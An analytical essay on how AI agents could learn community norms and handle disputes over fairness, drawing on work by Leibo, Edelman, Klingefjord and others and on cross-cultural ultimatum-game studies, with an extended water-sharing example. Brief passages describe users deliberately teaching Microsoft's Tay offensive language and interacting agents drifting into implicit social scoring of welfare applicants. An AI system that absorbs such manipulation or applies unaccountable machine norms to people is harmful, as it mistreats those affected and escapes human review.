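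Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that people who share a writer's social identity judge more accurately whether a post is toxic. They also describe software that gave high toxicity scores to posts by drag queens. One of these posts said "so proud of this bitch" about a friend the writer had seen on television. A moderator that learned from the people in the conversation would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But on a mixed forum, it would first have to know who belongs to which group, and many people have good reasons to keep that private.

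An agent that learns norms from observed practice gives the most influence to whoever does the punishing. In an office where women are expected to take the minutes, they may stay silent because complaining would lose them a promotion, and the agent will treat their silence as consent. Each time it then asks a woman to take the minutes, it gives newcomers and other agents more evidence that this is the custom.

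Leibo and colleagues accept that "appropriate" does not mean "morally good", and point out that people once considered slavery appropriate. They hope that communities with bad norms will lose members to better ones, but acknowledge that this works only if leaving is easy. Leaving a job is much harder than leaving a forum.

### Asking people what they value

A designer could instead ask people which norms they endorse. The easiest way is to collect preferences, for example by showing people two replies and asking which is better. But as Edelman and colleagues point out, preferences mix values with impulse, habit and social pressure. If a woman in the office says she would rather take the minutes than refuse, the designer cannot tell from her answer whether she likes the task or fears the grumbling.

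People can also help write an AI system's principles. In 2023, Anthropic had members of the public propose statements for a model's constitution and vote on one another's suggestions. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that statements with broad support are often too vague to guide a model. Two of their examples, that the AI "should be fun" and that it "should always do the right thing", would not help a moderator decide about the slur.

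Klingefjord and colleagues propose a moral graph, which is a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a particular situation. They built one with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation, as follows:

1. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who was considering an abortion asked what she should do.
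2. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to when it answered. If the participant offered a slogan, such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about real choices they had made and what had mattered to them then.
3. GPT-4 summarised the answers on a "values card". One such value was to help the girl find people with more life experience who could give her perspective. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.
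4. GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three and judged whether the person in each had become wiser.
5. If most of them agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the wiser one for that situation.
6. PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, then found the leading values. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, C gets credit from both judgments.

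The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. One arrow represented the judgment that helping someone put their own understanding into words was wiser than giving them a list of viewpoints. PageRank also gave weight to experience without anyone choosing experts. "Informed Autonomy" was the value that came up most often among participants who had faced a decision about abortion. It rose in the ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

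Edelman and colleagues call the moral graph a "thick" model of value. Such a model restricts what can count as a value and records how values support or improve on each other. Preference rankings and free-text principles do neither.

Edelman and colleagues also say that 89% of the trial's participants thought both the process and the outcome were fair. The original questions were somewhat narrower. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% felt the process represented them well. Separately, each participant saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place. That is an impressive result for questions about abortion and parenting. But 11% of 500 people is about 55, and it matters whether they were spread across the sample or came mostly from one group.

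A bigger problem is that the researchers had GPT-4 write the stories and told it to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may have agreed partly because the stories were persuasive, a risk Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. They could test for this by also generating stories in which the person's values change in the opposite direction. If participants approved of those changes just as often, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's writing more than wisdom.

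This is one form of a general objection to asking people. Whoever chooses the participants and words the questions has a great deal of power over the answer. The trial included only Americans, and nobody had yet trained a model on the graph, so participants judged a map of values, not an agent's behaviour. Klingefjord and colleagues also admit that their method cannot settle conflicts in which one side has to lose. The office case may be one of these, since each time a woman is spared writing up a meeting, a man has to do it.

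### What everyone affected could accept

An agent could also ask which rule the people affected would have reason to accept. This idea comes from contractualism, a moral theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed. In his view, a principle is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. According to *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), objections must be personal (about the interests of someone affected), individual (about the effect on one person, not the total effect on many people) and generic (ones that anybody in that position would have, whatever their tastes).

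In the office, a woman can object that the custom takes up dozens of hours of her time each year and may keep her from being promoted. A man can object that taking turns would require an hour or two of his time each month. Her objection is stronger, even if ten men share his, because the theory compares individual objections and does not add them up. On the forum, members of the minority can object that a total ban punishes them for friendly talk among themselves, while other users can object only to reading a word they dislike. The hardest case is a member of the minority who finds the word painful whoever says it. Her objection might be strong enough to justify a filter or a warning, though probably not a ban.

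Software can imitate this reasoning in two ways. In virtual bargaining, it simulates what the parties would agree to if they could negotiate. In universalisation, it considers what would happen if everybody acted the same way. If everyone refused to take minutes, there would be none, so universalisation rules out refusing without a good reason. But it does not settle whose turn it is. The result also depends on how one describes the act. The same post could be described as "everyone uses the slur", which sounds terrible, or as "every member of the minority uses it with friends", which sounds harmless.

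Current models' answers to such questions are not very consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested how five models ranked moral principles, using six sets of cases for each model. When the researchers presented the same trade-offs in reverse order, the result changed in 26 of the 30 sets. In one of Grok's rankings, a principle fell from first place to second-to-last.

Other test results seem less alarming. According to the Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), Tennant and colleagues found that four leading models changed a moral judgment in 0–22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. The two findings are compatible, because ranking seven principles involves 21 pairwise comparisons. If reordering changed each comparison 10% of the time, independently of the others, about 89% of rankings would change in at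 least one place (1 − 0.9²¹). Still, a moderator that reversed one decision in ten because the evidence came in a different order would be hard to trust.

Training can make a model's verdicts more consistent without making them fairer. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), 14.3% of verdicts flipped when the options swapped places before training, and 6.6% did after. But when both sides of the same conflict told their story, the trained model still agreed with each of them in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. For example, it may agree with a woman when she describes the dispute over minutes, and with her manager when he describes it. This fault is especially bad for contractualist reasoning, which requires weighing both sides of the same case. Putting four well-chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt worked better, reducing flips to 2.1% of verdicts and this bias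 to 26.8% of cases.

Letting models think for longer seems to help a little. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that it made three of five leading models more consistent when the demographic details of a case changed, and none less consistent. It hardly changed how much the five models agreed with each other overall.

A model may give consistent answers without reasoning about the case. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), models gave nearly the same kind of moral argument for six very different dilemmas, whereas people usually adapt their reasoning to the problem. Models may also need an explicit instruction to think about agreement. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) examined contractarianism, a related theory that bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. None of 621 stable chains of reasoning relied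 on it alone, though all three models tested could use it when told to.

Better models may fix much of this, but not the deeper problem that the people affected have not agreed to anything. The model invents their reasons and then decides which are reasonable. Eriksson and colleagues found that models underestimate how much everyday norms differ between societies, so a simulated villager in Algeria may bargain like an American. Simulated bargaining is therefore more useful for drafting a proposal than for approving one. An agent could use it to notice that the custom about minutes is hard to justify to women, and then ask the women about it.

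### Would people agree in the end?

Some researchers hope to find a single set of values that would suit everybody. The best-known proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), would have an AI system act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had matured further together.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue against this aim in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing … quilt*. They think much work on AI safety rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Their own approach assumes that disagreement will last.

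Leibo and colleagues have three main reasons for not aligning AI with a shared core of human morality. First, many moral disagreements persist even when people get more education, information and time to think. Second, people cannot easily tell which of their convictions other cultures share, because breaking a local custom can feel just as wrong as breaking a universal rule. An attempt to write down the shared core is therefore likely to include its writers' own customs. Third, societies do not need such a core. Legislators who disagree about nearly everything can still pass laws, because they accept the procedure. Leibo and colleagues would replace the question "How do we align AI with human values?" with "How can we live together?"

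A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that his proposal applies only where people's wishes would converge, so it would impose nothing where they would still differ. But somebody has to judge where wishes would converge, and Leibo and colleagues would expect that person to mistake local agreement for universal agreement. This is a good reason for caution about any particular list of shared values, though it doesn't prove that there are none.

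An objection that is harder to answer is that living together peacefully is itself a value, and not everyone accepts it. Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes". They say that a diverse society depends on widely held rules of procedure and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes, and they defend these as practical requirements rather than timeless truths. Either way, an agent would have to treat them as limits on what a community may teach it. Both sides therefore need some limits, and their practical disagreement is mainly about how many there should be and how confident anyone can be about them.

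Some changes in norms can be better than others, even when disagreement persists. Edelman and colleagues argue that the rejection of slavery was progress, which people can defend with reasons such as everyone's equal dignity. An agent that could only record that the norm had changed would have no basis for resisting a return to accepting slavery.

### Leaving it to institutions

People who keep disagreeing can still agree on who decides. When communities overlap, an agent can look to courts, legislatures and elected moderators. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield and her co-authors give the example of religious groups in the United States, which make their own norms within limits that the larger society sets. The constitution lets them shun members who dress immodestly or have sex before marriage, but they may not physically abuse children or break federal anti-discrimination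 law.

Institutions can also change a norm without confusing a community. Legislatures began to require seat belts and to require businesses to serve customers of all races, and after a period of adjustment, people knew what to expect. An agent could follow such a change on the day it took effect, without first seeing hundreds of people punished.

This answer works less well for small matters. Employment law may forbid paying women less, but it might not cover who takes the minutes, and no legislature has considered what a word means among friends on one forum. The forum's users could elect moderators, but if everyone has one vote, the other 9,700 will again outvote the 300 members of the minority. Reserving some decisions for the people they mainly affect would help, though somebody must then choose which decisions those are.

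The most serious danger is that an institution may look legitimate but be unjust. In 1955, Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama. Both local custom and the law were against her, so an agent that deferred to either would have told her to move. Hadfield and her co-authors would call an institution democratic only if it respects people's equal worth and the people it governs ultimately control it. But an agent that checks whether an institution meets this standard is making its own moral judgment, and models do not yet make such judgments reliably.

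None of the four answers is good enough alone, but they fail in different cases. An agent can safely copy local practice when mistakes matter little, such as how colleagues sign off their emails. If a norm puts most of the burden on one group, the agent should look for more evidence than silence that the group accepts it, for example by asking its members privately. Law can set the outer limits, and contractualist reasoning can help the agent notice cases that the law has missed. In the office, the assistant could propose taking turns, explain why, and let the staff decide anonymously, so that nobody has to object in public.

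The choice is harder for a company whose customers want to teach its model something vile. Leibo and colleagues give the example of an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They do not think one policy can cover every case, because a company that blocks such uses is also a powerful outsider overruling a community. That concern doesn't justify having no limits, but it is a reason for the company to publish them and let people challenge them.

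### Norms that arise among machines

Agents may also develop norms that no human community has held. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), writing in *Science Advances*, describe the experiment that produced the group preference for one name discussed earlier. Language-model agents played a naming game in which each earned a reward for choosing the same name as its partner. Baronchelli reports that the groups settled on shared names by themselves.

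In a simple model, a group can come to favour a name that no agent prefers on its own. Suppose agents choose A or B equally often at first. When two partners choose different names, each chooses again and picks A 60% of the time. A test of first choices would find no bias, but a mismatched pair starts with one A and ends with 1.2 on average. Mismatches therefore tend to make A more common, and a large group will almost certainly end up using it.

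The shared names are conventions, since agents used them only to match their partners. They would become norms if agents started to penalise those who used another name. Leibo and colleagues suggest that machines could sanction each other by restricting access to data, computing power or the network. They also expect machine norms to evolve, because agents will copy norms imperfectly and some versions will spread better than others. These norms could drift away from anything people want.

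An agent has much less reason to follow machine norms than human ones. A robot that sits in a resident's usual chair upsets someone who has arranged part of her life around sitting there. If programmers change the name that a group of agents uses, nobody is hurt (unless the agents have interests of their own, which is a separate question). A machine norm therefore matters mainly because of its effects on people. For example, if a norm helps delivery robots pass each other safely, other robots should follow it.

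But machine norms can also harm people who had no part in them. One of the dangers that Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) explore in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* is implicit social scoring in the welfare system. Suppose agents in several benefits offices come to treat slow replies as a sign of dishonesty, and each learns to distrust applicants whom the others distrust. An applicant who replies slowly because she is ill could lose support from every office, under a rule that no official wrote. Baronchelli makes a similar point about markets, where people authorise each bargain their agents make but not the terms that become standard across all of them. A reasonable safeguard is to give a machine norm no authority over people until an accountable institution has examined and adopted it, and to let anyone it affects appeal to a person.

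### How obedient agents could slow reform

Norms often improve because somebody breaks them. Leibo and colleagues use the term "norm entrepreneurs" for people like Rosa Parks, who break a norm in public to weaken support for it. They usually need others to join in, and many people will do so only after seeing enough others do it.

Suppose the office has ten people. One will object to the custom about minutes whatever happens, a second will object once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, until all ten object and the custom ends. If the third person is replaced by an AI agent that follows existing practice until a majority has turned against it, the objections stop at two, although the other seven people would have joined in turn if a third person had objected. In most real groups, a single conformist is less likely to stop objections from spreading, because several people may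 be ready to speak up at the same point. But if agents make up a large share of a workforce or a forum, their conformity could make a norm seem well supported when people are ready to abandon it.

Agents that readily joined protests would cause the opposite problem. A company could use a thousand of them to fake a popular movement. It would be better for agents not to count as members of the public. They could identify themselves as machines, and anyone who studies a community's norms, including another agent, could leave their behaviour out of the evidence.

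An agent can also comply with a norm without enforcing it. The assistant does little harm if it follows the office's dress code for its on-screen character, but it makes dissent riskier if it reports everyone who breaks the code. Designers could let agents enforce rules that protect people from serious harm and leave other violations to humans, who can decide whether a rule is still worth defending.

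A model that learned its norms from old text may keep applying a standard that people have dropped, so Leibo and colleagues want agents to keep learning from their communities. But users can exploit this kind of learning, as a group did in 2016 when they deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to use offensive language. Leibo and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn a new norm at once but act on it only after safety tests. The delay would protect a forum from a coordinated prank, but it would also hold back a real reform, because a system that only counts reactions can have trouble telling a small group of reformers from a small group of pranksters in the first few days.

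## Can one standard of fairness serve communities that disagree?

An agent that serves one village can learn how the villagers share water and follow their custom. If two villages with different customs draw on the same spring, following either custom means taking a side. How often agents will face this problem depends on how much ideas of fairness differ from place to place.

### How far do ideas of fairness differ?

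The best-known evidence comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money with a second player. If the second accepts, both are paid, and if the second refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish second player would accept any positive amount, so a selfish first player who expected this would offer almost nothing.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (*In Search of Homo Economicus*, 2001) ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, for stakes worth one or two days' wages. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamalera, who hunt whales in Indonesia, compared with about 44% in industrial societies.

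Refusals varied too. The Machiguenga refused only one offer, although more than three-quarters of their offers were below 30%. The Hadza of Tanzania refused 24% of all offers. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half about as often as low ones. Henrich and colleagues explain that in these two societies a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt.

In nearly every group where the researchers could estimate which offer would earn the most, people offered more than that, so fear of refusal alone probably doesn't explain their generosity. Two features of a society explained 68% of the variation in average offers: how much people gained from working together and how much they relied on markets. Whalers, for example, depend on cooperation because a boat needs a dozen or more people, while Machiguenga families mostly work alone. The 68% figure is rough, since it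 rests on fewer than 20 groups and on the researchers' own rankings of them. Age, sex and wealth made no clear difference to offers.

Children in different communities also reward work differently. *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, 2015) tested 155 children aged 4 to 11 from three communities: Germans; the Haiǁom of Namibia, who live partly by gathering and value equality; and the Samburu, Kenyan herders whose elders make most decisions. Pairs of children fished for magnetic cubes in a game rigged so that one caught nine and the other three. They then divided 12 treats with no adult in the room.

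In the typical German pair, the child with nine cubes took nine treats, while in the typical Haiǁom pair that child took seven. Samburu pairs often divided the treats very unequally, but the better fisher got the larger share in only 46% of pairs, which is consistent with chance. When an adult simply handed out the cubes nine to three, the typical split was six treats each in all three communities.

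Schäfer and colleagues suggest that Samburu children may have little practice at dividing things, so the result is weak evidence that the Samburu hold a different principle of fairness. *Preschoolers' Understanding of Merit in Two Asian Societies* found that Chinese and Japanese children of about five also reward work, so the contrast is not simply between the West and everyone else.

Adults disagree most sharply about luck. *Fairness Across the World* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Two workers did a job, and one received six dollars and the other nothing. Each participant could redistribute the money. Some participants learned that a lottery had decided who got the money, and others that the paid worker had done better work. For a third group, redistributing the money reduced the total.

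The choices show how common three views are in each country. In *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), egalitarians reject inequality whatever its source, meritocrats accept it when it comes from performance but not from luck, and libertarians accept it from either source. If 60% of people in a country accept inequality due to performance and 25% accept inequality due to luck, then 40% are egalitarians, 25% are libertarians and the remaining 35% are meritocrats.

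Norwegians allowed the least inequality and Chinese participants the most, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck. This is consistent with the Chinese preschoolers who rewarded work, because someone who accepts inequality from luck can also accept it from merit. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway that "luck" may also mean different things in different places, since in some cultures everything that happens has a meaning.

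People within a country also disagree. Almås and colleagues found that Norwegian 15-year-olds from poor, less educated families were more likely to be egalitarian than their classmates. So an agent that learns "the Norwegian standard" learns an average of several standards.

Some attitudes are much more widely shared. Henrich and colleagues found no society in which people behaved as purely selfish players would. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* tested 866 pairs of children and found that, by middle childhood, children in every society came to dislike getting less than a peer. Dislike of getting more was less consistent. Across the 60 countries, the source of an inequality mattered more to people than the cost of removing it. But these shared attitudes are not specific enough to settle how a resource should be divided. Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that everyone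 agrees shares should follow worth, but people mean different things by worth.

### Whose fairness do language models reproduce?

A designer might hope that a model addressed in the local language would adopt the local standard. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, play a version of the ultimatum game against each other, with 360 games in each language.

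| | English | Hindi | Gujarati | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average first offer, out of 100 | 43.3 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 38.0 |
| Acceptance rate (%) | 93.1 | 88.3 | 84.4 | 86.7 |

The lower offers in Punjabi and the lower acceptance rates in Gujarati and Punjabi were statistically significant. The pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt or wrote part of it in the local script. In a buying and selling game, language did not reliably affect who gained.

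Sinha and colleagues did not compare the models with people who speak these languages. The low Punjabi offers might reflect something in Punjabi texts about bargaining, or the models might be worse at the game in Punjabi. Deck and colleagues found that Spanish instructions led to much less agreement in groups of agents. They report that the Spanish-language agents started with more varied views and kept more of that variety. Their experiment also lacks a matching human comparison, because the students in the original study came from Poland, Canada and the United States.

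Giving the model a persona, such as a herder from a particular region, may also change its answer through the persona's wording rather than through anything the model has learned about herders. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler game in which one player decides the split alone. The models often strongly favoured fair splits, but their behaviour changed significantly with the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

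A model can also look better than it is if its training data includes the results it is tested against. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) uses "synthetic cultural agents" to stand in for people outside rich Western countries. Henrich and colleagues published their results on the Machiguenga in 2001, so a model that makes low offers when playing a Machiguenga farmer may only be repeating them. A stronger test would use a community whose results nobody has published yet.

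Even an agent that copied local people perfectly might not satisfy them. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,658 people. In one, participants judged eight of eleven splits, including every split that left the divider with more, less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a person did. The participants were all from Western cultures, so people elsewhere may not judge models and people differently in this way.

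Language and persona are therefore poor guides to which standard an agent should apply. They would not help an agent choose a standard for two neighbouring villages that speak the same language but disagree about how to share water.

### Three children and a flute

Some disagreements about fairness may come from habit and might disappear if people thought harder. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), describes one that remains after careful thought. Three children want the same flute. Anne is the only one who can play it. Bob is so poor that he has no other toys. Carla spent months making it.

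People who want things to go where they do the most good will favour Anne. Those who want to reduce inequality will favour Bob, and those who think people are entitled to what they make will favour Carla. The children agree on the facts, and most people who heard only one of the claims would find it convincing.

Sen's case shows that people can disagree about a division without anyone being selfish, confused or misinformed. An agent that supplies better information may clear up misunderstandings and still leave the disagreement unresolved. The case doesn't prove that the three claims are equally strong. One principle may be correct, and in real life a further fact often settles the matter, such as a promise by Carla to give Bob the flute.

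### A hundred units of water

Suppose a village of 40 people and a village of 10 share a spring that yields 100 units of water a year. The smaller village has watered its orchards from the spring for generations, while most families in the larger one arrived recently.

| Rule | Village of 40 | Village of 10 | Units per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| By head | 80 | 20 | 2 and 2 |
| By community | 50 | 50 | 1.25 and 5 |
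| By past use | 30 | 70 | 0.75 and 7 |

Each rule has a reasonable argument behind it. Everyone gets equally thirsty, which supports division by head. The villages govern themselves as equals, much as large and small countries each have one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. The smaller village planted its trees when nobody else wanted the water.

Each village will probably come to believe in the rule that favours it. Almås and colleagues describe evidence of a similar self-serving bias in people's beliefs about the causes of inequality. To counter this bias, an agent could ask people in both villages to judge a similar dispute between strangers, and then show everyone the answers. Like the participants in the 60-country experiment, they would have nothing to gain from their choices.

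The villages could also bargain. One standard approach gives each side what it would get without a deal and splits the remaining gain equally. The result then depends on what would happen if the talks failed:

| If talks fail | Village of 40 gets | Village of 10 gets | Gain from a deal | Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pump as fast as they can and waste water | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50/50 |
| The smaller village, which is upstream, takes what it wants | 10 | 50 | 40 | 30/70 |
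| A court divides the water by head after a costly delay | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80/20 |

Bargaining can therefore produce any of the three divisions, depending on the villages' relative power rather than the merits of each rule. An agent can accidentally change that balance of power. If the agent will impose division by head whenever talks fail, without loss to either village, the larger village has no reason to accept less than 80 units.

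### Who counts as a party?

Splitting the gain equally between the villages already treats them as two parties. If all 50 people shared the gain equally instead, the bargain in the first row would be 68/32.

Voting has the same problem. With one vote per person, the larger village wins 40 to 10 and can choose division by head. With one vote per village, the result is a tie, which usually leaves past use in place. Under division by community, the smaller village could split into two hamlets of five people each and claim two-thirds of the water.

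The same thing happens in Mendez and Kampik's child care example, where families with one child would prefer equal shares per family and larger families equal shares per child. An agent that starts with one account per village, or one per person, has already favoured one rule over another.

The list of parties may also leave people out. Farmers downstream depend on whatever the villages don't use, and the villagers' grandchildren will need water too.

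### Dividing the water without agreeing on fairness

The villages could guarantee everyone a minimum and argue only about the rest. If each person needs one unit for drinking, cooking and washing, 40 units go to the larger village and 10 to the smaller. The three rules apply only to the remaining 50 units, so the larger village gets a total of 80 units if those are divided by head, 65 if by community and 55 if by past use. The gap between its best and worst outcomes falls from 50 units to 25.

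However, the villages may argue about the size of the minimum. If it is two units each, nothing is left over, and the result is the same as division by head. Local customs may also leave some villagers with too little, for example if elders control the village's share. A minimum protects these people only if it overrides the custom.

Another way to choose is to have people pick a rule behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which village they would live in. Somebody has to set the odds, though, and the odds affect which rule people would pick. If you have an equal chance of being any of the 50 villagers, you can expect 2 units on average under every rule, and division by head is attractive only because it removes the risk. If you have an equal chance of landing in either village, you can expect 2 units by head, about 3.1 by community and about 3.9 by past use, so a person who doesn't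 mind risk would choose past use. The smaller village could also object that the veil hides the history its claim is based on.

If the villages can't agree on a fair outcome, they might agree on a fair procedure, such as drawing one of the three rules from a hat. On average, the larger village would get about 53 units. But the 60-country experiment shows that people disagree about whether to accept the result of a fair draw. Many people in China and India might accept it, while many Norwegians would want to correct it. The average also depends on which rules are in the hat. If the smaller village added a fourth rule, such as division by irrigated land, that gave the larger village 10 units and the smaller one 90, the larger village's average would fall to 42.5 units.

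Instead of leaving everything to one draw, the villages could take turns, using a different rule each year. The larger village would get the same average of about 53 units over three years. Taking turns works for sharing a television, but a single year with 20 units might kill the orchards.

Money could make up for such losses. Suppose the larger village values each of the 50 units between 30/70 and 80/20 at $16, and the smaller values each at $10. If the villages start from past use, the larger can buy all 50 units for between $500 and $800, and both gain. If they start from division by head, the larger village already has those units and pays nothing. The water is split 80/20 either way, but the smaller village is at least $500 worse off under division by head. So the villages would still have to agree on who owned the water to begin with.

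Payment can fail in other ways. A poor village may offer little for water it badly needs. People may also refuse money that they think would put them in someone's debt, as the Au and Gnau refused generous offers.

Finally, the villages could leave the decision to an authority that both accept, such as a national water court. But the judges have views about luck and merit too, and a court that answers to a national majority may favour whichever village lives more like that majority. If the villages are in different countries, there may be no court that both recognise.

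### What the agent should know, disclose and leave to people

An agent could help with any of these approaches, but each asks something different of it.

| Approach | The agent has to represent | It should disclose | People should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared minimum | What each person needs, including people with little say in their village | How it estimated those needs and who would fall short | The size of the minimum and the rules above it |
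| Veil of ignorance | Every position someone might end up in | The odds it used and the history it left out | The odds and the final choice |
| Fair procedure | Each rule and its likely result | Who proposed each rule, and a record that lets anyone check the draw | Which rules to include and whether to accept chance |
| Rotation or payment | The damage from a dry year and what the water is worth to each side | Who it assumes owns the water at the start | Ownership, and whether money can replace water |
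| Higher authority | Who has jurisdiction and what they have ruled before | How sure it is about how they would rule | Whom to trust with the decision, and any appeal |

The agent can publish its method and the starting point it assumes but, as in mediation, should keep each side's highest or lowest acceptable price private.

The minimum is the best starting point for the two villages. It protects the people whom a bad deal would hurt most and, in this example, halves the range left in dispute. Whoever hosts the talks should ask the villages to agree on the size of the minimum before anyone calculates what the other rules would yield, so that they argue about need rather than final totals.

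The villages could then agree on a three-year trial division of the rest, with help for the orchards in dry years. The agent can work out and compare hundreds of arrangements in minutes, which gives both sides more to choose from. But any trial creates a new record of past use. If the larger village receives 65 units a year during the trial, it will have a claim to 65 when the talks resume, so the smaller village may refuse the trial. The agreement should therefore state that water used during the trial won't count as past use.
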